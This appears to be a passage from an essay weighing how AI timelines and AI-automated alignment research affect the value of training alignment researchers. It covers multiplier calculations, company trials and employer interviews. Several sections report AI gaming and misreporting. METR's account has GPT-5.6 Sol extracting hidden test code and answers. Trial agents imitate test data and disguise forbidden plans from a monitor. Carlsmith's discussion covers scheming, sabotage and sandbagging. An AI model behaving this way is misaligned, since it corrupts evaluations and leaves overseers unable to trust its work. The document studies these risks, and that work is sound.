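break-even multiplier = exp((λ + γ) × difference in lag), where γ = ln(1 + yearly growth of the field).

If the field grows 20% a year, the multipliers for medians of 2, 7 and 12 years each rise by a factor of 2.2, from 4.4, 1.5 and 1.3 to about 9.5, 3.3 and 2.8. At that growth rate, γ is larger than λ for any median longer than 3.8 years, so how fast the field grows matters more than when the deadline falls. With Ord's 12-year median, it matters about three times as much.

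This weakens his five-year example when applied to research. A project that keeps 80% of its value after allowing for the deadline keeps only about a third after also allowing for 20% annual growth. A book or a new organization may avoid much of this loss because it can recruit people and so add to the growth, which an ordinary PhD student's papers don't usually do. For example, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined since.

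Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued for urgency in a comment on Lawsen's post. He objected that the 45% calculation values work equally in every year before the deadline. In 2023 he thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived if timelines were short. Doing a year of community building one year earlier would then make it 10–20% more valuable, and a year of labor now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later.

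At 40% growth, the formula gives multipliers of about 18, 6.4 and 5.3, which hardly any five-year route could reach. But Todd gave 40% as the growth rate at the time and used the lower rates for his conclusion, so assuming 40% for all five years overstates his case. At 10% growth, the multipliers are 6.5, 2.3 and 1.9, which is much less alarming for anyone whose median is more than a few years away.

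Todd also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence because each result builds on the last, so a hundred people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten years. The growth term doesn't include this effect. Accounting for it would make early research even more valuable, but it would favor people who can start now much more than people who would need to train first.

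The right growth rate is uncertain, and the published figures mostly describe related groups. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought labels as rough, puts past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 30% a year for non-technical AI safety work such as policy and advocacy. If AI agents count as part of the workforce, the amount of work could grow far faster than this. That is a good reason to apply a steep discount to work that agents can do and a smaller one to work they can't.

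Lawsen replied that Todd had left out several reasons why later work could be worth more. Work done just before AGI can draw on a much better idea of what AGI will look like. And if most newcomers are junior and need direction, a research lead may become more useful as the field grows. Todd agreed that work could get more valuable closer to AGI. The point about research leads seems especially important here, since it means the same growth makes a beginner's work less valuable and an experienced person's work more valuable. If five years of training reliably produced research leads and nine months didn't, using a single growth rate for both would undervalue the longer training.

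### Changing one assumption at a time

The remaining assumptions are easier to test without field growth, because it would otherwise swamp them.

The basic calculation assumes that people produce no research during training. Lawsen calls that badly wrong for a PhD, which he thinks is usually closer to an entry-level research job, although students on US-style programs often spend the first year or two partly in classes. If the person on the five-year route does research from the start of their third year, at half the speed of someone who took the nine-month route, the multipliers drop to 3.4, 1.4 and 1.2. This cuts the extra productivity the longer route has to supply by between a quarter and a third.

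Lawsen also argues that a PhD replaces the least productive years of a career instead of delaying the whole career. If we account for this by assuming that the person on the short route works at half speed until year five and at full speed afterwards, the multipliers become 2.7, 1.3 and 1.1.

But people also learn at work, which weakens the case for a PhD. If the nine-month researcher starts at full speed and has caught up by year ten, the PhD gives its holder an advantage for only five years. To break even, the PhD holder has to be 5.1, 2.3 or 2.1 times as productive during those years, depending on the forecast. This is a harder test than most discussions of PhDs apply, and nobody seems to know how quickly people without a PhD catch up.

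A mixture of forecasts makes the longer route look better than you might expect. If medians of 2, 7 and 12 years are equally likely, the correct multiplier is 1.4, found by adding up the expected years on each route across the three forecasts and then dividing. Averaging the three multipliers gives 2.4, which is wrong because the amount of work differs so much between forecasts. The two-year forecast accounts for only 8% of a nine-month trainee's expected research. Using the mixture's overall median of 5.2 years gives 1.8.

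The forecasters' own ranges have the same effect. Ord breaks down one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it gives a 28% chance of this arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If you spread each term's share evenly, let the last 10% fall beyond 25 years and end careers after 30 years, the multiplier is about 1.6. Using only the forecast's median of 2030 gives about 2. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so his multiplier would be higher now, but the gap between a full forecast and its median would remain.

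Some people think short timelines deserve more weight than their probability. Todd suggested that if short, medium and long timelines are equally likely, the community might do best to put something like 70%, 15% and 15% of its effort into them, because it can have more influence when timelines are short. Using those shares as weights on the three medians raises the mixture's multiplier from 1.4 to 1.7. The commenter on *Broad Timelines* adds that short timelines are riskier, that a world much like today's is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at short timelines stays fairly useful if timelines turn out long, while the reverse is less true.

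Forethought disagrees in part. It estimates that, assuming AI doesn't take over, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027, partly because a faster transition carries more risk that a few people end up with extreme power. Someone would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in the early scenario than in the later one for the early scenario to be the better target. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that condition, but thinks funders should still target the later scenario. It doesn't settle the matter for trainees, but they by definition can't start immediately.

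Extra weight on early-deadline worlds overlaps with the field growth term, which already makes those worlds count for more because the field is smaller in them. If a calculation includes both, the extra weight should reflect only the other reasons those worlds matter more, such as higher risk.

### How much work after the deadline matters

The most disputable assumption is that work after the deadline is worthless, and Lawsen listed it among the things his calculation left out. The assumption is wrong if AI overtakes human researchers before the point of no return, since people can then still direct and check the AI.

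Suppose a trained person keeps a residual value of 50% for two years after the deadline, meaning they contribute half as much per year as before. If that is true on both routes, the multipliers barely change. Both people have the same two years in which to contribute, but the one who trained quickly is more likely to have finished training by the deadline. If the period lasts ten years, both get much more done after the deadline, and the multiplier for a two-year median falls from 4.4 to 1.7.

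The result changes much more if only the longer route makes someone useful after the deadline. Perhaps a person with a fellowship can run experiments but can't judge an AI's research program, while a person with a PhD can do both. With a ten-year period, the multipliers fall below 1, so the longer route is worth more even if it makes nobody more productive before the deadline. With a two-year period, they fall only to 2.9, 1.4 and 1.2. The length of the period therefore matters as much as the share.

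| What changes (no field growth unless stated) | Median 2 years | Median 7 years | Median 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the basic calculation | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Field grows 10% a year | 6.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Field grows 20% a year | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Field grows 40% a year | 18 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Half-speed research from the third year of the longer route | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Nine-month researcher catches up by year ten | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
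| Residual value of 50% on both routes, for two years | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Residual value of 50% on both routes, for ten years | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Residual value of 50% on the longer route only, for ten years | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the field growing 20% a year | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Field growth and residual value change the answer most, in opposite directions. For medians of 7 and 12 years, 20% growth raises the multiplier more than any other change in the table except faster growth. A residual value that only long training provides is the only change that makes the longer route better at every median. The last row combines both changes, and the longer route is worse again, though good training could plausibly make up the difference. For someone with a median of two years, the two changes together cut the multiplier from 4.4 to 1.4.

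Moving the median from seven years to twelve changes the basic multiplier by about 0.2, while adding a residual value that only the longer route provides changes it by 0.3 to 3.8, depending on the median. So someone who wants to improve their estimate should probably spend less time on the median, unless it falls within the next two or three years, when each year of difference matters a lot.

### What the formula leaves out

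A break-even multiplier compares one kind of training with another. A funder can't use it to decide whether to train anyone at all or save the money for AI labor, because both trainees could be worth less than the saved money. Ord has a rough way to estimate the effect of later AI work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a topic, in time to be useful, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. Human work on the topic today is then worth about half as much as it would otherwise be. If the chance of the large AI contribution is 90%, human work is worth about a tenth as much, though he thinks it is hard to be that confident about most topics. This discount lowers the value of both kinds of training by the same proportion, so it leaves the multiplier unchanged but makes training less attractive compared with other uses of the money.

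The formula also shows how much more productive someone must become for training to be worthwhile, but it doesn't predict whether they will. No study seems to have measured how productive alignment researchers are after nine months of training and after five years. Lawsen thinks a person's fit with a particular PhD matters much more than their timeline. An average multiplier is little use to individuals if a PhD makes one person three times as productive and another less productive. Commenting on the same post, Tristan Cook agreed that fit matters but argued that shorter timelines should still raise the bar for doing a PhD, so that fewer people do one. The formula supports Cook's general point. With no field growth, reducing the median forecast from twelve years to seven raises the bar by about a fifth.

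The economics paper *Training in the Age of AI* models careers in which juniors do menial tasks in exchange for training, and AI increasingly does those tasks instead. In this model, if a fully trained graduate produces more than e (about 2.7) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, careers are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. This threshold concerns whether training is profitable for the people involved, and it compares an expert with a novice instead of two graduates. So even if a trainee would clear the threshold, a shorter training route could still be better for the research.

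The formula also assumes that people choose once and never change their minds, but Lawsen notes that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. A student whose timeline shortens can leave after two years and take a research job, which makes starting less risky than the five-year figures suggest. He also points out that people have time to notice and choose a longer route if AI progress slows, but that it is too late to switch once AGI arrives. He therefore thinks people should lean towards acting as if timelines are short.

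## How much alignment research AI does today

The dates in these calculations are all guesses, best checked against what AI can already do. A single percentage for all alignment research wouldn't be very useful, because AI is far better than people at some parts of the work and much worse at others.

### Four kinds of research task

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research into four kinds of task. He wrote the notes in March at the UK government's AI Security Institute because his team's strategy depended on when AI could do each kind. He thinks five properties determine how quickly AI takes over a task: how easy the output is to check, how precisely the task is specified, how fast results come back, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it draws on. Tasks that suit AI on one property tend to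 suit it on the others.

| Kind of task | Example in alignment research | Africa's forecast, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running a specified experiment | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation of most such tasks between September 2026 and March 2027 |
| Open-ended work within a known area | Designing a new test for sycophancy | AI could do week-long projects by mid-2027 if recent trends hold, though not a full research cycle |
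| Choosing and framing the question | Defining what it would mean for a model to fake good intentions, precisely enough to test for it | About a 2x gain from using AI to brainstorm, and no big jump before September 2027 |
| Judging directions and results | Deciding how far to trust a model when the evidence is mixed | The last to go, and not much of it before September 2027 |

Africa thinks most of his institute's projects are stuck at framing the question. Three of the five agendas he considered lacked questions precise enough to work on. He had little to measure this with, and asked readers whether they knew of a good benchmark. He also has a stake in the answer, since his team's main job is the judgment he expects AI to take over last.

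Parts of the forecast already look out of date. He expected well-specified theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind experiments, judging partly by FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with checkable answers. In March the best model solved 37.5% of its hardest tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, had solved 97.6% of a corrected version. The lag may therefore be shorter than he expected, at least for theoretical work on problems someone else has already stated.

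### Experiments that someone else has specified

AI is strongest at tasks like making training code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs each time it releases a model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

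OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization, though an hour of running time isn't necessarily an hour of useful work.

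OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. A single correction counts as an intervention, so agents may have needed little help on many of these tasks. However, the figure leaves out tasks they failed.

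The early end of Africa's window has passed. The companies' figures support his view that AI does much of the execution, but a system that usually needs a nudge to get through a day's work isn't close to full automation.

### Open-ended work with a score to improve

Fellows at Anthropic have worked on at least three trials this year in which AI agents devise ways to improve a model's behavior and software scores the result. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that retrains a language model, with very little human help, to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

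The April trial, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a strong one as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

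The agents' best method also worked on math problems (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47). The second-best method worked on math but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there and scored it in a simple way, so the method might still work. Anthropic attributes the result to the agents' tendency to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

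*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, describes the much larger trial that Chen and colleagues ran in August with the $4-an-hour agents. Four agents first surveyed the literature on one alignment failure. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected any that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. If the code passed, the research agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to retrain a small open model, and a separate program scored the outcome.

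The score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that a method closed. If a model scores 0.4 on a benchmark before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues tested each failure on three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

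The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents never saw, mostly held up in simulated conversations that played no part in selecting the methods, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks are much stronger than the ones in April.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the research team implemented them. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, on three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed to score above zero or reduced the model's general abilities.

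How much better the agents did than people depends a lot on the measure. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Because the people had only one try, Chen and colleagues don't call any of this a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

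Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea about which training method to try first and another 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. That looks bad for anyone training to direct agents, but the experiment didn't test whether people are better than agents at choosing the question, because others had already chosen the failures, benchmarks and rules.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tried something closer to the plan for automated alignment, in which one model aligns its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 optimized its score on the same simulated conversations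 used in the final comparison, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with more than these ten failures.

### Open-ended work with no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research with no metric to optimize. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the findings. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

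One question was how the "personas" that language models take on are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data have drifted beyond what a certain kind of model can handle. Only the first is close to alignment research. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees, chips for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did the engineering themselves. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the research team, because nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

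The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections. The graders found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build could not work.

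The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Across about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same problems. The model found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly worked without. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left by the time it reached a promising approach.

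This is the best evidence so far that AI can't yet do a whole research project, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already reached their own answer to the question. One grader, Africa, had listed defining a persona among the framing questions he didn't expect AI to master by September 2027. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. The team discloses this and shares the reviews and logs. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits what that model can do in advanced AI research. They plan a larger round with newer models, and a different result should change people's minds quickly.

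### Choosing questions and judging results

Almost nobody has measured this directly. *When AI builds itself* describes the closest test, which Anthropic built from 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, took a wrong turn that they later corrected. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

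Anthropic picked moments where the person had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than its researchers. Newer models do improve on the same test, if you trust a Claude model as the judge. Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to work on for the next six months.

OpenAI found that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write. That might be because agents are bad at planning or because researchers prefer to do it themselves. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with AI reviewers is also hard to interpret. The reviewers rejected two bad papers but never saw a good one, so the experiment doesn't show whether they can recognize good work.

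There is little evidence that AI is bad at these tasks, and about as little that it is getting good at them. Anthropic argues that AI's skill at them may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, each person would direct far more work than before even if Claude never develops good research taste.

### How much work AI leads inside the companies

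The most quoted figure is Anthropic's. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Led" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

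Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this result the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, so a task Claude leads could still take as long as before. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings.

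The index covers AI research in general, and Anthropic hasn't given a separate figure for alignment research. Safety work is a small part of the total. In one week in July, it used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. The share of alignment research that Claude leads could therefore be well above or below 26%.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In March, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic survey, which the company had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating AI research. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence either way, because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and earlier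 evidence that people judge their own speedup badly.

### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Independent tests avoid having companies grade themselves, but models sometimes cheat on them. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

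METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. METR (2026) estimates that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite would take a person eight hours or more. Without the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

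METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers reliable. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The same test of the same model produced time horizon estimates of 11 hours and 270 hours. Someone planning a career around these estimates could conclude from the first that human researchers will be needed for years, or from the second that their work is nearly over. Even a reliable estimate would measure performance on software tasks with a known right answer, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents could already do that part of a researcher's job.

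### Why a good score may not carry over

Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded by making hundreds of attempts and keeping whatever scored well. This works only if each attempt takes little time and compute and there is a reliable way to compare the results. Many alignment questions meet neither condition. A failure that appears only after an AI has worked on its own for several days takes many long runs to observe, so Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such problems. Other failures have no benchmark because they are too new or were too rare in weaker models. In Jan Wehner's forecast, capabilities research gets its advantage largely from having more of this kind of feedback.

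The tests also favor the problems AI is good at. Anthropic says it chose an unusually suitable problem for the April trial because it had a single objective measure of success. Both Anthropic trials showed how easily a score can mislead. The method that reached 0.97 did not measurably improve a production model. In the August trial, when agents could see only one benchmark for a failure instead of several, the methods they found did not generalize.

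Agents also cheat to raise the score. In the August trial, the monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a lucky result. In ten it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method. The monitor could catch them because the trial had explicit rules and the agents' written reasoning often revealed the cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the trial without an automatic score, but an agent that takes a shortcut on an open question may not break any rule, and its conclusion would just be wrong.

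Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, think the main danger is that the research looks convincing but contains a critical error that neither people nor AI notice, leaving everyone confident that the next system is safe. They think this danger would remain even if the AI were honest, and distinguish it from sabotage by the AI and from a failure to find a way to align the next system, which people and AI would at least know about. A bad method usually gets a bad score on a scored task but might get published on a vague one, so people may still have to judge the results.

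There are two serious replies to this. First, researchers keep turning vague problems into ones that can be scored. Deception in language models now has public benchmarks, for example, and agents made rapid progress on it as soon as they could use those benchmarks. Second, Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would automatically generate a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. If the tool worked, AI could start on new failures almost as soon as people noticed them.

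The other reply is that quantity might make up for a lack of taste. Anthropic suggests that agents running huge numbers of cheap experiments could stumble on ideas an excellent researcher would have thought of. I don't think this helps much with unscored questions, because someone still has to recognize the good result among thousands of mediocre ones. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck. It hopes that better weak-to-strong supervision will eventually let it train agents to judge work on vague questions too, but nobody has shown that yet.

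### Signs that the deadline is close

Higher benchmark scores and longer time horizons are poor signs, because AI can already do most of what they measure. For someone training to do alignment research, these would be better evidence:

- Researchers give agents their own unpublished alignment questions and would accept the resulting papers, several times in a row. So far the best grade is 2 out of 6.
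- Agents drop a failing approach and start again without a person telling them to. This was what Kirgis and colleagues' agents most clearly failed to do, and it would show up in the logs before the papers became good.
- An AI company uses a method that agents discovered in a model it releases, because it beats the company's own method on tests the agents had no chance to optimize for. The August result came close, but on tests that Sonnet 5 could optimize for.
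- Experienced researchers lose to agents in a fair contest, where both sides get the same feedback and can revise their ideas. If a team of agents also does no better with an expert choosing its questions, then even the skill of directing them is losing its value.
- The share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that need human help at OpenAI drops from over half to a small minority, and agents start doing much of the planning.
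- Anthropic reports AL5 work in safety research. At that level, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use with no human involved.
- An AI turns a vague worry into a precise test, and researchers elsewhere adopt it because it captures the worry better than their own tests did.

OpenAI's March 2028 target would involve several of these at once. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher OpenAI wants by then as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI announces that it has built one, it will matter who judged whether the questions were any good and whether any of them were about alignment. Using its own measurements, OpenAI declared its "intern" a success while people were still stepping in on most of the longer tasks.

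Which signs matter depends on the job. Someone who trains mainly to run experiments that others design should probably assume that their deadline is already close, since AI does most of that work at the leading companies. Someone who trains to frame questions has seen little evidence that their deadline is close, but may not get much warning. Africa thinks progress could come in bursts. He can't think of anything that would speed up framing and judgment more than an easy way to check claims about alignment. He also suspects that research taste might be a product of general reasoning, which could improve all at once.

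## What trained people would still do

Even if AI acquires research taste sooner than expected, somebody has to decide whether to believe the research it produces. Those who want to train people now are mostly betting that this will take human experts. If they are right, trained people will still be very useful once AI does the research. They will be of almost no use if AI can reliably check its own work, or if people can't check it at all.

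### Which research people can hand over

Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) starts from the idea that a task is much easier to automate when developers can recognize good work, because they can train an AI directly on their judgments of its output or use those judgments to see which changes help. He therefore sorts research by how people check it.

In the easiest cases, people can judge research by watching a number, as capabilities researchers often can and alignment researchers sometimes can. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can settle many disputes with another experiment or a mathematical proof. He puts a lot of current alignment research in this category, including the finding that a model trained to write insecure code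 becomes misaligned in other ways. He thinks this research has an advantage over biology because researchers can look inside a model and run new experiments at computer speed.

Conceptual research is harder to check. It includes research agendas, descriptions of how an AI could become dangerous, and safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Research is conceptual in this sense if nobody can test it when they need to judge it, whether or not the idea is original. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't fit this definition because it made predictions that physicists could test. Claims in philosophy and futurism can rarely be tested this way, and disagreements in both fields often persist.

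Carlsmith's plan is to automate the testable work first and then do a huge amount of it, partly to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to use an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that were missing from its training data. If they succeed, they have a method for getting expert work out of an AI without being experts. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, then test whether AI helps readers find mistakes they had missed. Scoring these tests requires people who know the right answers, so the plan uses a lot of expert time early on, even if it saves expert time later.

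He doesn't know how far such methods will go. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge new string theory research, even with AIs debating it for them. He may also have the order wrong, since conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and by 2025 he already thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

### When the AI may be working against its reviewers

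Reviewers have to examine an AI's work more closely than a colleague's because they know less about why the AI wrote what it did. They usually know that a colleague wanted the paper to be right. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect couldn't have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were superintelligent.

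The problem is much worse if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers to gain power. A scheming AI could sabotage research by hiding flaws in it. It could also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately withholds good research it could have done. Careful reviewers can catch sabotage, at least in principle, but they may not notice what the AI has withheld. Someone who has done the research has at least a rough idea of what a strong researcher should have found, which is probably the best reason to want supervisors with research experience.

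Carlsmith sees several ways to get safe research from AIs despite the risk of scheming. The first AIs capable of the research might not scheme, and in 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models did. If they do scheme, developers might detect and prevent it. As a last resort, developers could use research from scheming AIs and check all of it extremely well. He thinks this option should scare people, and that it is more feasible for experiments than for conceptual work. Human expertise matters most in this last case and least if the AIs don't scheme.

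### The work that remains

Even if the AIs doing the research were honest, people would still have difficult work, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In the early stage they describe, agents run experiments and improve scores while people choose the goals. People also judge whether a result would hold outside the experiment and whether a model has improved or only learned to do well on the measure. They then combine all the evidence into one estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. At a later stage, agents also invent the measures and assemble the estimate, and people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

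Some of the errors would look strange to a human reviewer. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Other errors would be hard to see because they appear only when papers are compared. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least one in twenty. A reviewer has to know the field well enough to notice the shared assumption.

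Bowkis and colleagues, however, worry about these tasks because human judgment on them is systematically flawed. They don't argue for training more people, and they expect that choosing and training the judges better would help but probably wouldn't be enough. Training an AI on human approval also tends to leave in place the errors that people miss. Eventually the AI may rely on arguments that no human can follow, and human review would then add nothing, even if the AI badly needed checking.

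The case for training therefore holds only if AI research needs checking and trained people are better at checking it than beginners or other AIs. The second condition is far from certain. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skill, includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on decision and creative tasks, mostly with older kinds of AI. In those experiments, combining people with AI did not guarantee a better result.

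### How many people this takes

If people had to read everything AI researchers produced, the number of reviewers needed would grow as fast as the AI's output. Carlsmith suggests letting the research continue while people review it, with reviewers stepping in only when they find a problem.

Suppose 300 experienced people each spend 1,000 hours a year checking results, and a careful check takes 40 hours. Together they could do about 7,500 checks a year. Chen and colleagues' agents made 1,601 attempts in a single trial, so 300 people couldn't check everything. They could probably check every result that a company relies on when it decides to release a model, but somebody has to know which results those are. If an agent picks them, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people are trusting the agent's judgment about what matters.

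This suggests a need for hundreds of people with excellent judgment, and perhaps not for many thousands of ordinary reviewers. They would have to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing, recognize when several results share a weakness, decide what evidence would be enough to trust a model, and design tests of the checking methods. They would need enough practical experience to follow an agent's code and logs, but the ability to run a standard experiment by hand would matter much less.

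Some of this demand comes before the deadline. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give AI feedback, which could delay automation. He also worries that people will expect to leave the problem to AI and become complacent about how much human work is needed first. People who are already skilled can help with this work now, but a beginner may finish training after most of it is done.

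### What employers told MATS Research

The best evidence about which skills employers expect to need comes from interviews MATS Research held in late 2025, mainly with team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the questions were about technical work.

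The reported shortage of mentors makes itself worse, because beginners without supervisors don't get the experience they need to become senior. Since a bad hire takes up so much of a supervisor's time, employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. Mentors are not the only constraint, because a few larger organizations had the capacity to take more people but were stopped by internal limits on headcount.

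Some teams at the leading companies said AI had "completely changed" their processes within three years. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors. Over the next two to five years, as demand for junior people falls, the organizations expect to place more value on research taste, strategic judgment, work that depends on dealing with people, and the ability to direct AI systems.

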